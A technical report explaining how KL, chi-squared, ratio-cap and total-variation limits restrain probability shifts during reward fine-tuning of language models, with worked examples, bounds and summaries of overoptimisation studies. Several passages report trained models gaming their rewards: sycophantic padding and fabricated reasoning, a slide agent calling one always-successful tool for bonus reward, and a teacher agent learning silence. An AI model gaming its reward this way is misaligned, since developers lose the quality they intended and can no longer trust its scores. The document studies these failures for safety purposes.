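# Divergence limits in language model fine-tuning: how KL, chi-squared and coverage constraints restrain the concentration of probability

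## Reference models, rewards and two kinds of concentration

A divergence limit restricts how far training may move a language model from the version it started from. Developers use such limits when they fine-tune a model to score well on a reward, which pushes the model towards high-scoring answers. A divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. Several are in use, including the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence. They restrain different changes, so a model can stay well within one limit while exceeding another.

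### Policies and rewards

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. A sampler draws one, appends it, and repeats the step until the response ends. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1})

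where H is the number of tokens. Researchers call a model seen this way a policy, the term in reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The whole response counts as one action. With the prompt held fixed, π(y) is enough notation.

Reward fine-tuning changes this distribution by repeating three steps. The model samples responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and a weight update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Because the probabilities sum to one, the total probability of the other responses falls by the same amount.

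In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a second network that developers fit to human choices between pairs of responses. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response a to response b with probability e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)), where r is the person's underlying reward. They then fit the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores the responses, for instance by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

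A reward model, and sometimes a checking program, is only a proxy for what its developers want. Training optimises the proxy reward, a score meant to stand for the quality they want, which is called the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) formally defines a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of some base policy. In one of its examples, a traffic simulator has a few autonomous cars among human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as everyone drives more or less as people do. When Laidlaw and colleagues optimised average speed directly, the autonomous cars blocked the highway on-ramps, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramps at a standstill.

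Reward hacking like the blocked on-ramp also occurs in language models. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists padding, sycophantic agreement and fabricated reasoning as examples.

Overoptimisation occurs when true reward falls while the proxy reward is still rising. The term comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which connects it with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Measuring true reward is expensive because it takes human judges, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of responses. When they optimised a policy against each proxy, the gold score first rose and later fell.

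Overoptimisation differs slightly from reward hacking, which Laidlaw and colleagues define as occurring when the optimised policy has a lower true reward than the base policy. Overoptimisation begins earlier, at the peak of the true reward curve, when the policy may still be much better than the base policy.

### Why developers keep the policy near a reference

The reference policy, π_ref, is the model before reward training, typically after supervised fine-tuning on example responses. The preference data usually consist of its responses. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the policy can drift away from the responses that people judged and end up where the reward model is inaccurate. Keeping the policy near π_ref keeps it where the reward model is more likely to be accurate.

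There are other reasons to limit divergence. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, list language drift and catastrophic forgetting (the loss of earlier abilities) alongside overoptimisation. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) adds stable training and fluent text.

A divergence budget relative to a reference policy is a widely used safeguard against overoptimisation, though "consensus recipe", the term used in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), is a little too strong. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that some recent work on reasoning models drops the KL penalty altogether, on the ground that it is needlessly conservative for long chains of reasoning. The case for a limit is strongest where a learned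 reward model supplies the score, and weaker where a reliable program does.

### Five measurements on three responses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which the reference policy produces three responses to a prompt, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward combines true quality with a spurious feature, which favours the third response so strongly that the worst response gets the highest score. The proxy still ranks the better of the two common responses higher, so it looks accurate on ordinary samples.

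Suppose that training on this proxy ends with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20, and call the result policy A. Average true quality has dropped from 0.743 to 0.68. We can now measure how far the policy has moved.

The **density ratio** of a response, π(y)/π_ref(y), is how many times more likely the response is under the trained policy than under the reference model. For policy A the ratios are 0.816, 0.816 and 10.

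The **KL divergence**, in the direction that most training uses, is the average logarithm of the density ratio over the trained policy's own responses:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Policy A gives 0.8 × log 0.816 + 0.2 × log 10, which is −0.162 + 0.461, or 0.298 nats. This direction is also called reverse KL. It is convenient for language models because the probability of a response is a product over tokens, so the logarithm of its density ratio is a sum that training code can add up as the text is generated. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, so the code estimates the average from samples.

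**Forward KL** swaps the two policies and averages over the reference policy's responses: Σ π_ref(y) log [π_ref(y)/π(y)]. For policy A it is 0.98 × 0.203 − 0.02 × 2.303, or 0.153 nats. The third response's probability grows tenfold, but this has little effect on the total because the reference policy gives that response a weight of only 0.02.

The **chi-squared divergence** (χ²) is the average of (density ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's responses. Here it is 1.653, of which the third response contributes 0.02 × 81 = 1.62 and the other two together contribute 0.033.

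The **coverage coefficient** is the average density ratio over the trained policy's responses. Here it is 0.8 × 0.816 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.653. It always equals 1 + χ². Expanding the square in χ² gives the average squared ratio over π_ref, minus 1, and that average equals the average ratio over π because multiplying π_ref(y) by the ratio gives π(y). The coefficient is named for how well samples from the reference policy cover the responses that the trained policy favours. A high value means that the trained policy often gives responses that are rare in those samples.

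A **ratio cap** is a limit M on the density ratio of every response, rather than on an average over responses. Policy A satisfies a cap of 10 and violates any lower one.

Papers scale χ² differently. Laidlaw and colleagues use the form above, which this report follows throughout. Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½, so their coverage coefficient is 1 + 2χ². In their training objective, they also use the same symbol for the average density ratio itself. As they note, shifting and rescaling make no difference to the method, but the same numerical limit or penalty weight can have different effects in different papers.

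### Rare answers that grow, common answers that take over

Policy A shows the first kind of concentration, in which an output that was rare under the reference policy becomes more probable. Exploits of the reward model typically spread this way. An odd response with a high proxy score occurs once in fifty samples, or once in a million, and training makes it more frequent.

Suppose instead that the first two responses are equally good and that training ends at 0.97, 0.01 and 0.02; call this policy B. No bad answer has gained probability, but one of the two good answers has nearly vanished, and a user who asks the question many times will get the same reply almost every time. In this second kind of concentration, called mode collapse, probability gathers on one or a few kinds of answer that were already common before training, even though others are as good.

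| | Policy A: rare exploit grows | Policy B: common answer takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.02 |
| Largest density ratio | 10 | 1.98 |
| Reverse KL (nats) | 0.298 | 0.623 |
| Forward KL (nats) | 0.153 | 1.572 |
| χ² | 1.653 | 0.940 |
| Coverage coefficient | 2.653 | 1.940 |

Which policy has moved further from the reference depends on the measure. Policy B has moved further by KL divergence in either direction, while policy A has moved further by χ², coverage and the largest ratio. A ratio cap of 2, or a χ² limit of 1, would rule out policy A but allow policy B. So a limit can restrain the growth of rare outputs and still allow the policy to concentrate on common ones.

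None of these numbers depends on quality either, so the divergences are the same whether the shift was an improvement or a loss of good alternatives. With the original values, where the first response is the best, moving to policy B raises average quality from 0.743 to 0.887.

Mode collapse arises in RLVR because the reward does not favour variety. A checker typically returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so, as Dymetman notes, a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same score as one that spreads over all of them. With mode collapse, accuracy on a single attempt rises while pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, falls for large k, sometimes below its value before training.

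In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 requests for a one-word answer, in most cases eight times each. Asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. Such figures pool all the models, so they reflect agreement between models as well as how narrow each model's answers are. The narrowness also can't be attributed to reward training alone. In the open models whose intermediate versions Parikh could test, supervised fine-tuning moved answers towards the common ones more than any other single training stage.

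Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, found something similar in one line of the open Olmo 3 models. Supervised fine-tuning on the reasoning traces of two teacher models removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity, and the later reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty, restored a little of it. When the reference policy is already this narrow, a policy that stays close to it will also be narrow.

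The two kinds of concentration can also occur together. *Learning to Present* (2026) reports a training run for an agent that makes slide presentations, with the KL penalty set to zero. One of the agent's tools, which only reviewed the current slides, always returned a success signal, and every successful step earned a bonus of 0.01. The agent ended up exploiting this bonus by calling that tool and nothing else.

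### Penalties, hard limits and where they apply

A developer can impose any of these divergences in two ways. A penalty subtracts the divergence D from the reward, with a weight β that sets the strength of the regularisation:

maximise (average proxy reward) − β × D(π, π_ref)

A hard limit fixes a budget K instead:

maximise (average proxy reward) subject to D(π, π_ref) ≤ K

The penalty reduces the objective as divergence grows, while the hard limit caps the divergence. For an ordinary bounded reward, a given β leads to some final divergence, and a hard limit set at that value would have led to much the same policy. The difference matters when the reward changes, because a high enough proxy reward can outweigh the penalty on a large divergence, whereas a hard limit rules out that divergence however high the reward. The usual formulas for both average the divergence over prompts, so a policy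 may stray far on a few prompts if it stays close on the rest.

Choosing β or K requires judgement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that a strong penalty keeps the policy close to a reference that may not be very good, while a weak one lets the policy exploit the proxy reward.

Aouad and colleagues offer a rule for setting a hard KL limit from the amount of preference data. In their mathematical model, the achievable gain in true reward grows as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where M is here the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. Raising K much beyond log M therefore brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful limit by only about 2.3 nats. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, fit the predicted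 curve closely, though the gold model again stands in for human judgement.

The limit can act at sampling time instead of shaping the model's weights during training. A sampling-time method draws several responses from the reference policy and uses the proxy reward to choose among them. Best-of-N sampling, for example, returns the highest-scoring of N responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) treats the outcome of this selection as a policy. That policy also has density ratios and a coverage coefficient, and it can also overoptimise, because a larger N makes it more likely that a rare, overrated response is drawn and selected.

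## How much a divergence limit allows a rare output to grow

For any set of responses to a prompt, such as all those that exploit a particular flaw in the reward model, let p be the probability that the reference policy produces a response from the set, and q the probability that the trained policy does. In policy A, the set was a single response, whose probability grew from p = 0.02 to q = 0.20. A limit on the divergence caps q, and the cap depends heavily on which divergence the developer limits.

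The mathematics comes from learning theory, where the unwanted event is usually an algorithm doing much worse on new data than on its training data. Issa, Esposito and Gastpar (2019), in *Strengthened Information-theoretic Bounds on the Generalization Error*, bound the probability of such an event under one distribution, given its probability under another and the KL divergence between the two. This bound holds for any pair of distributions, so it applies to a trained policy and its reference.

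### Why merging outputs cannot raise a divergence

Suppose we record only whether each response falls in the set. A response does so with probability p under the reference policy and q under the trained policy. The divergence between these two yes-or-no distributions is never larger than the divergence between the policies themselves.

This holds because each divergence is an average, over the reference policy's responses, of some function f of the density ratio t. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) lists the functions: t ln t for reverse KL, (t − 1)² for χ², and ½|t − 1| for total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. All three are convex (their graphs never bend downwards), so the average of f over several ratios is at least f of the average ratio.

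Within the set, the average ratio is q/p. Outside it, the average is (1 − q)/(1 − p). Replacing every ratio by the average of its group can therefore lower the divergence or leave it unchanged, which gives

p · f(q/p) + (1 − p) · f((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ D(π, π_ref)

Information theorists call this the data processing inequality. Merging responses can hide a divergence completely. Policy B, for example, moved the probabilities of the first two responses from 0.49 each to 0.97 and 0.01, a divergence of 0.623 nats. An observer who cannot tell those two responses apart sees a total of 0.98 before and after, and measures a divergence of zero.

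Merging leaves the divergence unchanged when the ratios within each group are equal. A policy can therefore reach the bounds below by multiplying the probability of every response in the set by one factor and the probability of every response outside it by another.

### The ceiling under each limit

For a **KL limit** of K nats, the inequality becomes

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

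The left side rises steadily from 0 at q = p to ln(1/p) at q = 1, so any K below ln(1/p) fixes a largest possible q. Issa and colleagues show that no bound that uses only p and K can be tighter. No simple formula solves it for q, but there is a useful approximation. The left side equals q ln(1/p) + (1 − q) ln(1/(1 − p)) − h(q), where h(q) is the entropy of the coin and never exceeds ln 2. The middle term is never negative, so dropping it leaves

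q ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)

The approximation depends on the set's original probability p only through its logarithm. It is good when the divergence limit K is large and poor when K is small. When p is one in a million and K is 0.1 nats, the approximation gives a ceiling of 0.057, while the exact ceiling is 0.012.

For a **χ² limit** of C, the two groups contribute (q − p)²/p and (q − p)²/(1 − p), which add up to (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Hence

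q ≤ p + √(C · p(1 − p))

For a rare set this is close to √(Cp). Esposito and colleagues state a slightly looser version, √((1 + C)p).

Under a **ratio cap** of M, no response can become more than M times as likely. This also holds for any set of responses, so q ≤ M·p follows without a merging argument.

Under a **total variation limit** of δ, q ≤ p + δ, because total variation is the largest change in the probability of any set. This maximum increase is the same however rare the set was.

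The table gives these values for two sets, with reference probabilities of one in a million and one in a trillion.

| Limit | Highest q if p = 10⁻⁶ | Highest q if p = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL of 1 nat | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| Reverse KL of 10 nats | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| χ² of 1 | 0.001 | 0.000001 |
| Ratio cap of 10 | 0.00001 | 10⁻¹¹ |
| Total variation of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A KL limit of 1 nat allows a one-in-a-million response to become 95,000 times more likely. The logarithm of 95,000 is about 11.5, and the response has a weight of 0.095 in the KL average, so it contributes 1.09 nats. The other responses each become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.09 nats and brings the total to about 1. χ² averages the ratio itself, without the logarithm, so the same policy has a χ² of about 9,000.

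A limit on χ² also limits KL, which is at most ln(1 + χ²) because an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. The coverage coefficient 1 + χ² is at most the ratio cap M, so a cap of 10 guarantees a χ² of at most 9 and a KL of at most 2.3 nats. But a KL limit implies no useful limit on χ², which is why Huang and colleagues call χ² the more aggressive form of regularisation.

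The limits also differ in how rare a set of outputs must be to guarantee that its probability stays below 1% after fine-tuning. Under a cap of 10, the set's original probability p must be below one in a thousand. Under a χ² limit of 1, p must be below roughly one in ten thousand, and under a KL limit of 1 nat, it must be below about 10⁻⁴⁶.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) claim in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that KL regularisation ensures that very bad outcomes which are unlikely under the base policy remain very unlikely. The bounds support this only for very small budgets or for outcomes whose probability under the base policy is far below one in a million.

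Total variation is worse. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a developer maximises reward under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those that maximise the reward, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. Moving a tenth of the probability uses up the same amount of the limit whether it goes to a common response or to one that the reference policy would never give, so the optimiser moves it to whichever response has the highest reward. A finite KL divergence, by contrast, keeps a response at zero if its reference probability is exactly zero, but this protection rarely applies in full because a language model gives almost every string some probability.

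Forward KL also does little to limit the growth of rare outputs. It exchanges the two policies, so the set's own term is weighted by its original probability p and is negligible. The divergence is then close to ln(1/(1 − q)), where q is the set's probability after fine-tuning. A limit of 1 nat therefore allows q to reach about 0.63, whether p was one in a million or one in a trillion.

### What the worst case leaves out

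Every figure in the table is a maximum over all policies within the limit. Policy A reaches its maximum because it reduced the probabilities of its two common responses by the same factor. Policy B has a KL divergence of 0.623 nats, which would have allowed the third response's probability to rise from 0.02 to about 0.31. That probability stayed at 0.02, and all of the divergence came from changes to the other two responses.

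Training reaches the ceiling only if it samples the rare response and if making that response more likely raises the expected reward more than any other use of the same divergence budget. A run that draws 100,000 responses from the reference policy has only about a one-in-ten chance of including a one-in-a-million response. The chance improves if training first makes similar responses more common, and under a heavy-tailed reward a single such response can justify using most of the budget. Even so, the ceiling of 0.095 should not be read as a forecast of what 1 nat of training does.

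In another respect, the table is too optimistic, because it treats one prompt, while developers usually limit the average divergence over many. An average of 0.1 nats allows a divergence of 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred and none on the others. On those prompts, the one-in-a-million response could reach a probability of 0.76. Its average probability over all prompts would be 0.0076, which is below the ceiling of 0.012 for an overall budget of 0.1 nats.

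### What it costs to give only one kind of answer

The same inequality also limits concentration from the other side. Suppose the trained policy puts all its probability on some set of responses that had a total reference probability of s. Setting q = 1 and p = s gives the least divergence that any such policy can have:

- KL of at least ln(1/s)
- χ² of at least 1/s − 1
- a largest density ratio of at least 1/s

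A policy that moves all its probability into a set diverges least from the reference policy if it keeps the reference policy's proportions within the set, for example by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every response outside the set. All three measures then equal their minimums. A limit on any of them therefore restricts how small the set's reference probability can be. Under a KL limit of 10 nats, the set must have at least 1/22,026 of the reference probability. Under a χ² limit of 1 or a ratio cap of 2, it must have at least half.

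These guarantees are weak where the reference policy already favours one kind of answer. Suppose half of its answers to a question open with a compliment. A policy that always opens with one has a KL of only 0.69 nats, a χ² of 1 and a ratio of 2. Any moderate limit allows this, and one strict enough to prevent it would leave very little room for improvement. The limits also guarantee that a policy covers a share of reference probability, not a number of different answers. In the three-response example, a single response holds 0.49 of the reference probability, so a policy can give that response every time with a KL of 0.71 nats. This is why the measured loss of diversity in trained models fits within ordinary limits.

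Forward KL is the exception, because it becomes infinite if the trained policy gives zero probability to any answer the reference policy might produce. A forward KL limit therefore keeps every such answer possible, but it does little to stop a rare answer from becoming more likely.

Features that are common individually can be rare in combination. Suppose that ten features each occur in half of the reference answers, independently of one another. All ten then occur together in 1/1,024 of reference answers. A policy whose answers always include all ten has a KL divergence of at least 6.9 nats (ten times 0.69) and a χ² divergence of at least 1,023. A KL limit of 10 nats therefore allows a policy to always include all ten features, whereas a χ² limit of 10 allows it to always include only three.

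The minimums allow a fairer comparison between the limits than the table did, because a KL limit of 1 nat has no natural correspondence to a χ² limit of 1. A KL limit of 0.69 nats, a χ² limit of 1 and a ratio cap of 2 are each just loose enough for a policy to move all its probability onto responses that hold half of the reference probability. Under these limits, a one-in-a-million response can reach a probability of 0.068, 0.001 and 0.000002 respectively. A KL limit of 10 nats matches a χ² limit of 22,025 and a ratio cap of 22,026, and the ceilings rise to 0.76, 0.15 and 0.022. The ceilings stay in the same order as the limits loosen, but the ratios between them shrink.

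### How the divergences grow with length

The log density ratio of a response is the sum of the log density ratios of its tokens. The KL divergence of the whole response therefore equals the expected sum of the KL divergences at each token, where the trained policy generates the preceding text. This is true even when the tokens depend on one another.

χ² behaves differently. If the tokens are independent under both policies, the average of the product of their ratios equals the product of their averages. The coverage coefficient 1 + χ² of the response is then the product of the coefficients of its tokens. Suppose that training rewords answers slightly, with a coefficient of 1.01 at every token. Over 50 tokens the product is 1.64, which is a χ² of 0.64. Over 500 tokens it is about 145. The KL divergence over those 500 tokens is at most 500 × ln 1.01, or about 5 nats, and it is nearer 2.5 if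 every ratio stays close to 1.

A χ² limit that a developer chose by looking at short answers can therefore forbid harmless rewording in long ones. Raising the limit to 144 allows the rewording, but it also raises the maximum probability that fine-tuning can give a one-in-a-million response from 0.001 to 0.012. The new maximum is still far below the 0.41 that a KL limit of 5 nats would allow.

A ratio cap on whole responses similarly allows less change per token as the response gets longer. If every token in a 500-token response becomes more likely, a cap of 10 allows an average factor of only about 1.005 per token. Applying the cap of 10 to each token separately would leave the whole response almost unrestricted, since the cap on a 500-token response would then be 10⁵⁰⁰.

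In real text, tokens depend heavily on the ones before them, so a change can produce much less divergence than its effect on the text suggests. Suppose the reference policy opens with a certain word once in a thousand responses, and the trained policy always does. If the trained policy then continues exactly as the reference policy would after that word, all later tokens have a ratio of 1. The KL divergence is 6.9 nats and the χ² divergence is 999, regardless of the response's length. Yet the opening word may have changed the language, the tone or the whole plan of the answer.

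### Exact strings are expensive and kinds of answer are cheap

Length also explains why KL protects well against one fixed long text, even though it is lenient towards rare sets. If the reference policy gives each successive token of a 500-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. A policy that always produced that answer would have a KL divergence of about 347 nats from the reference policy.

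In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a policy that outputs one exact string with probability α and otherwise copies the reference policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is about α ln(α/p), where p is the string's reference probability and is much smaller than α. They applied this formula to a string that an automated search had found by looking for high scores from a reward model. The string's log-probability under the reference model, a version of Llama 2 tuned for chat, was about −1,340. A policy that outputs it in 1% of responses has a KL divergence of 13.35 nats. The same policy has a χ² divergence of roughly 10⁵⁷⁸, which is above any limit that anyone would set.

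The reference probability of a kind of answer is the sum of the probabilities of the many strings that express it. Any particular refusal, flattering reply or wrong proof may be as improbable as any other long text, but the whole category may account for one response in ten. The trained policy can raise the probability of every string in the category by the same factor, and the divergence is then exactly what it would be if there were only two outcomes, inside the category and outside it. If a kind of answer makes up a tenth of the reference responses, a policy that always gives that kind of answer has a KL divergence of 2.3 nats from the reference, however long the answers are and however many forms they take.

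Cohen and colleagues ran an experiment in which an agent found this kind of answer. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation with a student, and its reward was the sentiment score of the student's replies. The open model Mixtral served as both the student and the reference policy. An ordinary KL penalty was hard to tune, because once the agent found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed a penalty weak enough to let it learn. The researchers therefore built a hard limit into the agent's network, which capped the total KL at 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

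With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student was silent too, and an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and scored 0.5. The agent's first few empty turns used up much of the divergence limit. Later ones added very little divergence, because the reference model itself continues a pattern of empty turns with high probability. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent switched to silence less reliably.

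Cohen and colleagues advise developers to think in terms of total KL rather than KL per token. A 10-nat limit looks strict when averaged over the transcript, at less than 0.04 nats per token. When the researchers lengthened the conversations and kept the total budget fixed, the average per token fell further. But empty replies remained about as frequent under the 10-nat limit and became more frequent under the 20-nat limit, since more of the conversation came after the switch.

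## The KL penalty in language model training

Developers who regularise with KL usually set a penalty weight β rather than a limit on the divergence. The policy's final divergence and the probability that a rare output can reach then depend on the rewards as well as on β. Both are easy to calculate because the best policy under a KL penalty has an exact formula.

### The policy that maximises reward minus the penalty

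For a single prompt, training with a reverse KL penalty maximises

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y)/π_ref(y)]

where r is the proxy reward. Consider the policy

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln [π\*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β ln Z. If we substitute this for r(y) in the objective, π_ref cancels and leaves

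J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this proof and notes that the result was already known in control theory.

The density ratio of a response y under the optimal policy is exp(r(y)/β)/Z. If every reward lies between 0 and R, then Z is at least 1, and no ratio can exceed exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A KL penalty therefore caps the ratio when the reward is bounded, but the cap is very loose, and halving β squares it.

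Suppose that a one-in-a-million response exploits the reward model and scores 1, while every other response scores 0. The optimal policy changes abruptly as β falls:

| β | Largest possible density ratio | Probability of the exploit at the optimum | KL at the optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 148 | 0.00015 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 0.022 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 1.6 million | 0.62 | 7.8 |
| 0.05 | 485 million | 0.998 | 13.8 |

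The switch happens where exp(1/β) is about 1/p. For a one-in-a-million response, that is a β of about 0.072. A developer who tunes β by watching the average reward might see little wrong at 0.1, then find that at 0.05 the model produces almost nothing but that response.

Only differences in reward matter, because adding a constant to every reward changes Z by the same factor as the numerators. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two responses a and b directly:

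ln [π\*(a)/π\*(b)] = ln [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

Policy A, which raised the probability of a bad response from 0.02 to 0.20, is optimal when β is 0.1 and the proxy reward for that response is only 0.25 higher than for the other two. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that value, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the relative probability of the higher-reward response by more than 10⁴³.

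The ratio of π\* to the reference policy grows exponentially with the reward because KL contains a logarithm; under a χ² penalty, it grows only linearly. The ratio has no cap if the reward has no upper bound, and the penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed. However, π\* is the result of perfect optimisation, and a real run may end far short of it.

### Reading the penalty as Bayesian inference

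The formula for π\* has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and then rescales. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, take the reference policy as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. The optimal policy is then the posterior, and training is an attempt to approximate it.

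Without a KL penalty, the policy with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on several if they tie. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward model would prevent this, because the objective does not reward variety. Adding the KL term changes the goal from finding the best response to matching a distribution that keeps some of the reference policy's fluency and diversity.

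In this reading, β represents how much to trust the reward. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes a strong penalty as producing a modest update, whereas a very weak one amounts to taking the observation almost as absolute truth. Halving β squares the likelihood, as a Bayesian would after receiving the same evidence from two independent sources. But lowering β does not make a reward model's errors independent. If the model scores a response too highly, a small β counts the same error many times.

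With a checker that returns 1 or 0, the evidence multiplies the odds of a correct answer by exp(1/β). If the reference policy is right 10% of the time, the optimal policy for β = 0.1 is right 99.96% of the time. As β approaches zero, the posterior approaches the reference policy with its wrong answers filtered out. Korbak and colleagues suggest a similar target for a dialogue system that must never curse. This target removes every response containing a curse and leaves the others in their original proportions.

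The Bayesian view also separates the choice of target from the method of reaching it, which seems to me the most useful part of the argument. Developers can approximate the same posterior by training or by filtering samples, and a bad result may mean the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

Korbak and colleagues are less persuasive when they argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework altogether. They reason that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while matching a target distribution works without reinforcement learning, so the KL term must account for the success. But several later reasoning models trained well with no KL term. Korbak and colleagues also concede that their account offers little help in choosing β and does not explain why average reward in RLHF grows roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence.

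### What the penalty did for true reward

That square root also appears in the curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to the gold scores in their 2022 experiments. The gold model, which stood in for human judges, labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they kept a tenth of these for testing. Most of their policies had 1.2 billion parameters. Writing d for √KL, they found that the gold score followed

- d(a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling
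- d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The constant a describes the early gain, and b describes how quickly the proxy's errors erode it. Larger proxies had a smaller b. For reinforcement learning, one value of a fitted proxies of every size.

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value when the KL divergence reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-N, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-N curve from data up to N = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and its predictions remained accurate up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

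Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same improvement. The same number of nats can therefore correspond to very different amounts of optimisation under the two methods, so a KL budget that suits one may not suit the other.

Gao and colleagues ran most of these experiments without a KL penalty. When they varied the penalty coefficient β, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as early stopping would. It also raised the proxy score at a given distance without raising the gold score, which widened the gap between them.

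This is weaker evidence against KL penalties than it may seem. The comparison used one policy size and one proxy size, and Gao and colleagues warn that the result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. Their training algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), also limits how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, so the runs with β = 0 still had some restraint. But the result fits the mathematics, because a penalty on distance contains no information about which high-scoring responses are good.

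Later work extended the curves to direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods overoptimise too. With quality measured by GPT-4's verdicts, the reinforcement learning curve fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Smaller models and models trained under tighter KL budgets relied more on simple features such as length, so a tight budget does not necessarily favour subtler improvements.

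*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compared several values of β on a summarisation task with a 1-billion-parameter model. A method that suppressed updates where the reward model was unreliable reached a higher peak gold reward, at a moderate KL, than training with any of those values.

Moving the reference can also improve the trade-off. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested reference resets, which periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each stage reaches its optimum, i stages multiply the original reference by exp(i·r/β), which is also the target of a single penalty with weight β/i. Resets still gave better results than lowering the weight to β/i at stage i, which in turn did better than keeping β fixed. Two procedures with the same optimum can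 produce different policies because neither fully reaches it. The proposed explanation is that each reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model has been accurate so far.

### What the training code penalises

Training code estimates the KL divergence from the tokens that the policy samples. Let s be the reference policy's probability for a sampled token divided by the trained policy's probability, which is the inverse of the density ratio. There are three common estimators:

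- K1 = −ln s
- K2 = ½(ln s)²
- K3 = s − 1 − ln s

K1 and K3 both average to the KL divergence over tokens sampled from the trained policy. K3 adds s − 1 to K1, and this term averages zero because s averages exactly 1 over those tokens. If the reference policy gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the KL divergence is 0.020 nats. K1 is 0.182 for the first token and −0.223 for the second, while K3 is 0.016 and 0.027. K3 is never negative and, for policies this close together, varies much less from sample to sample.

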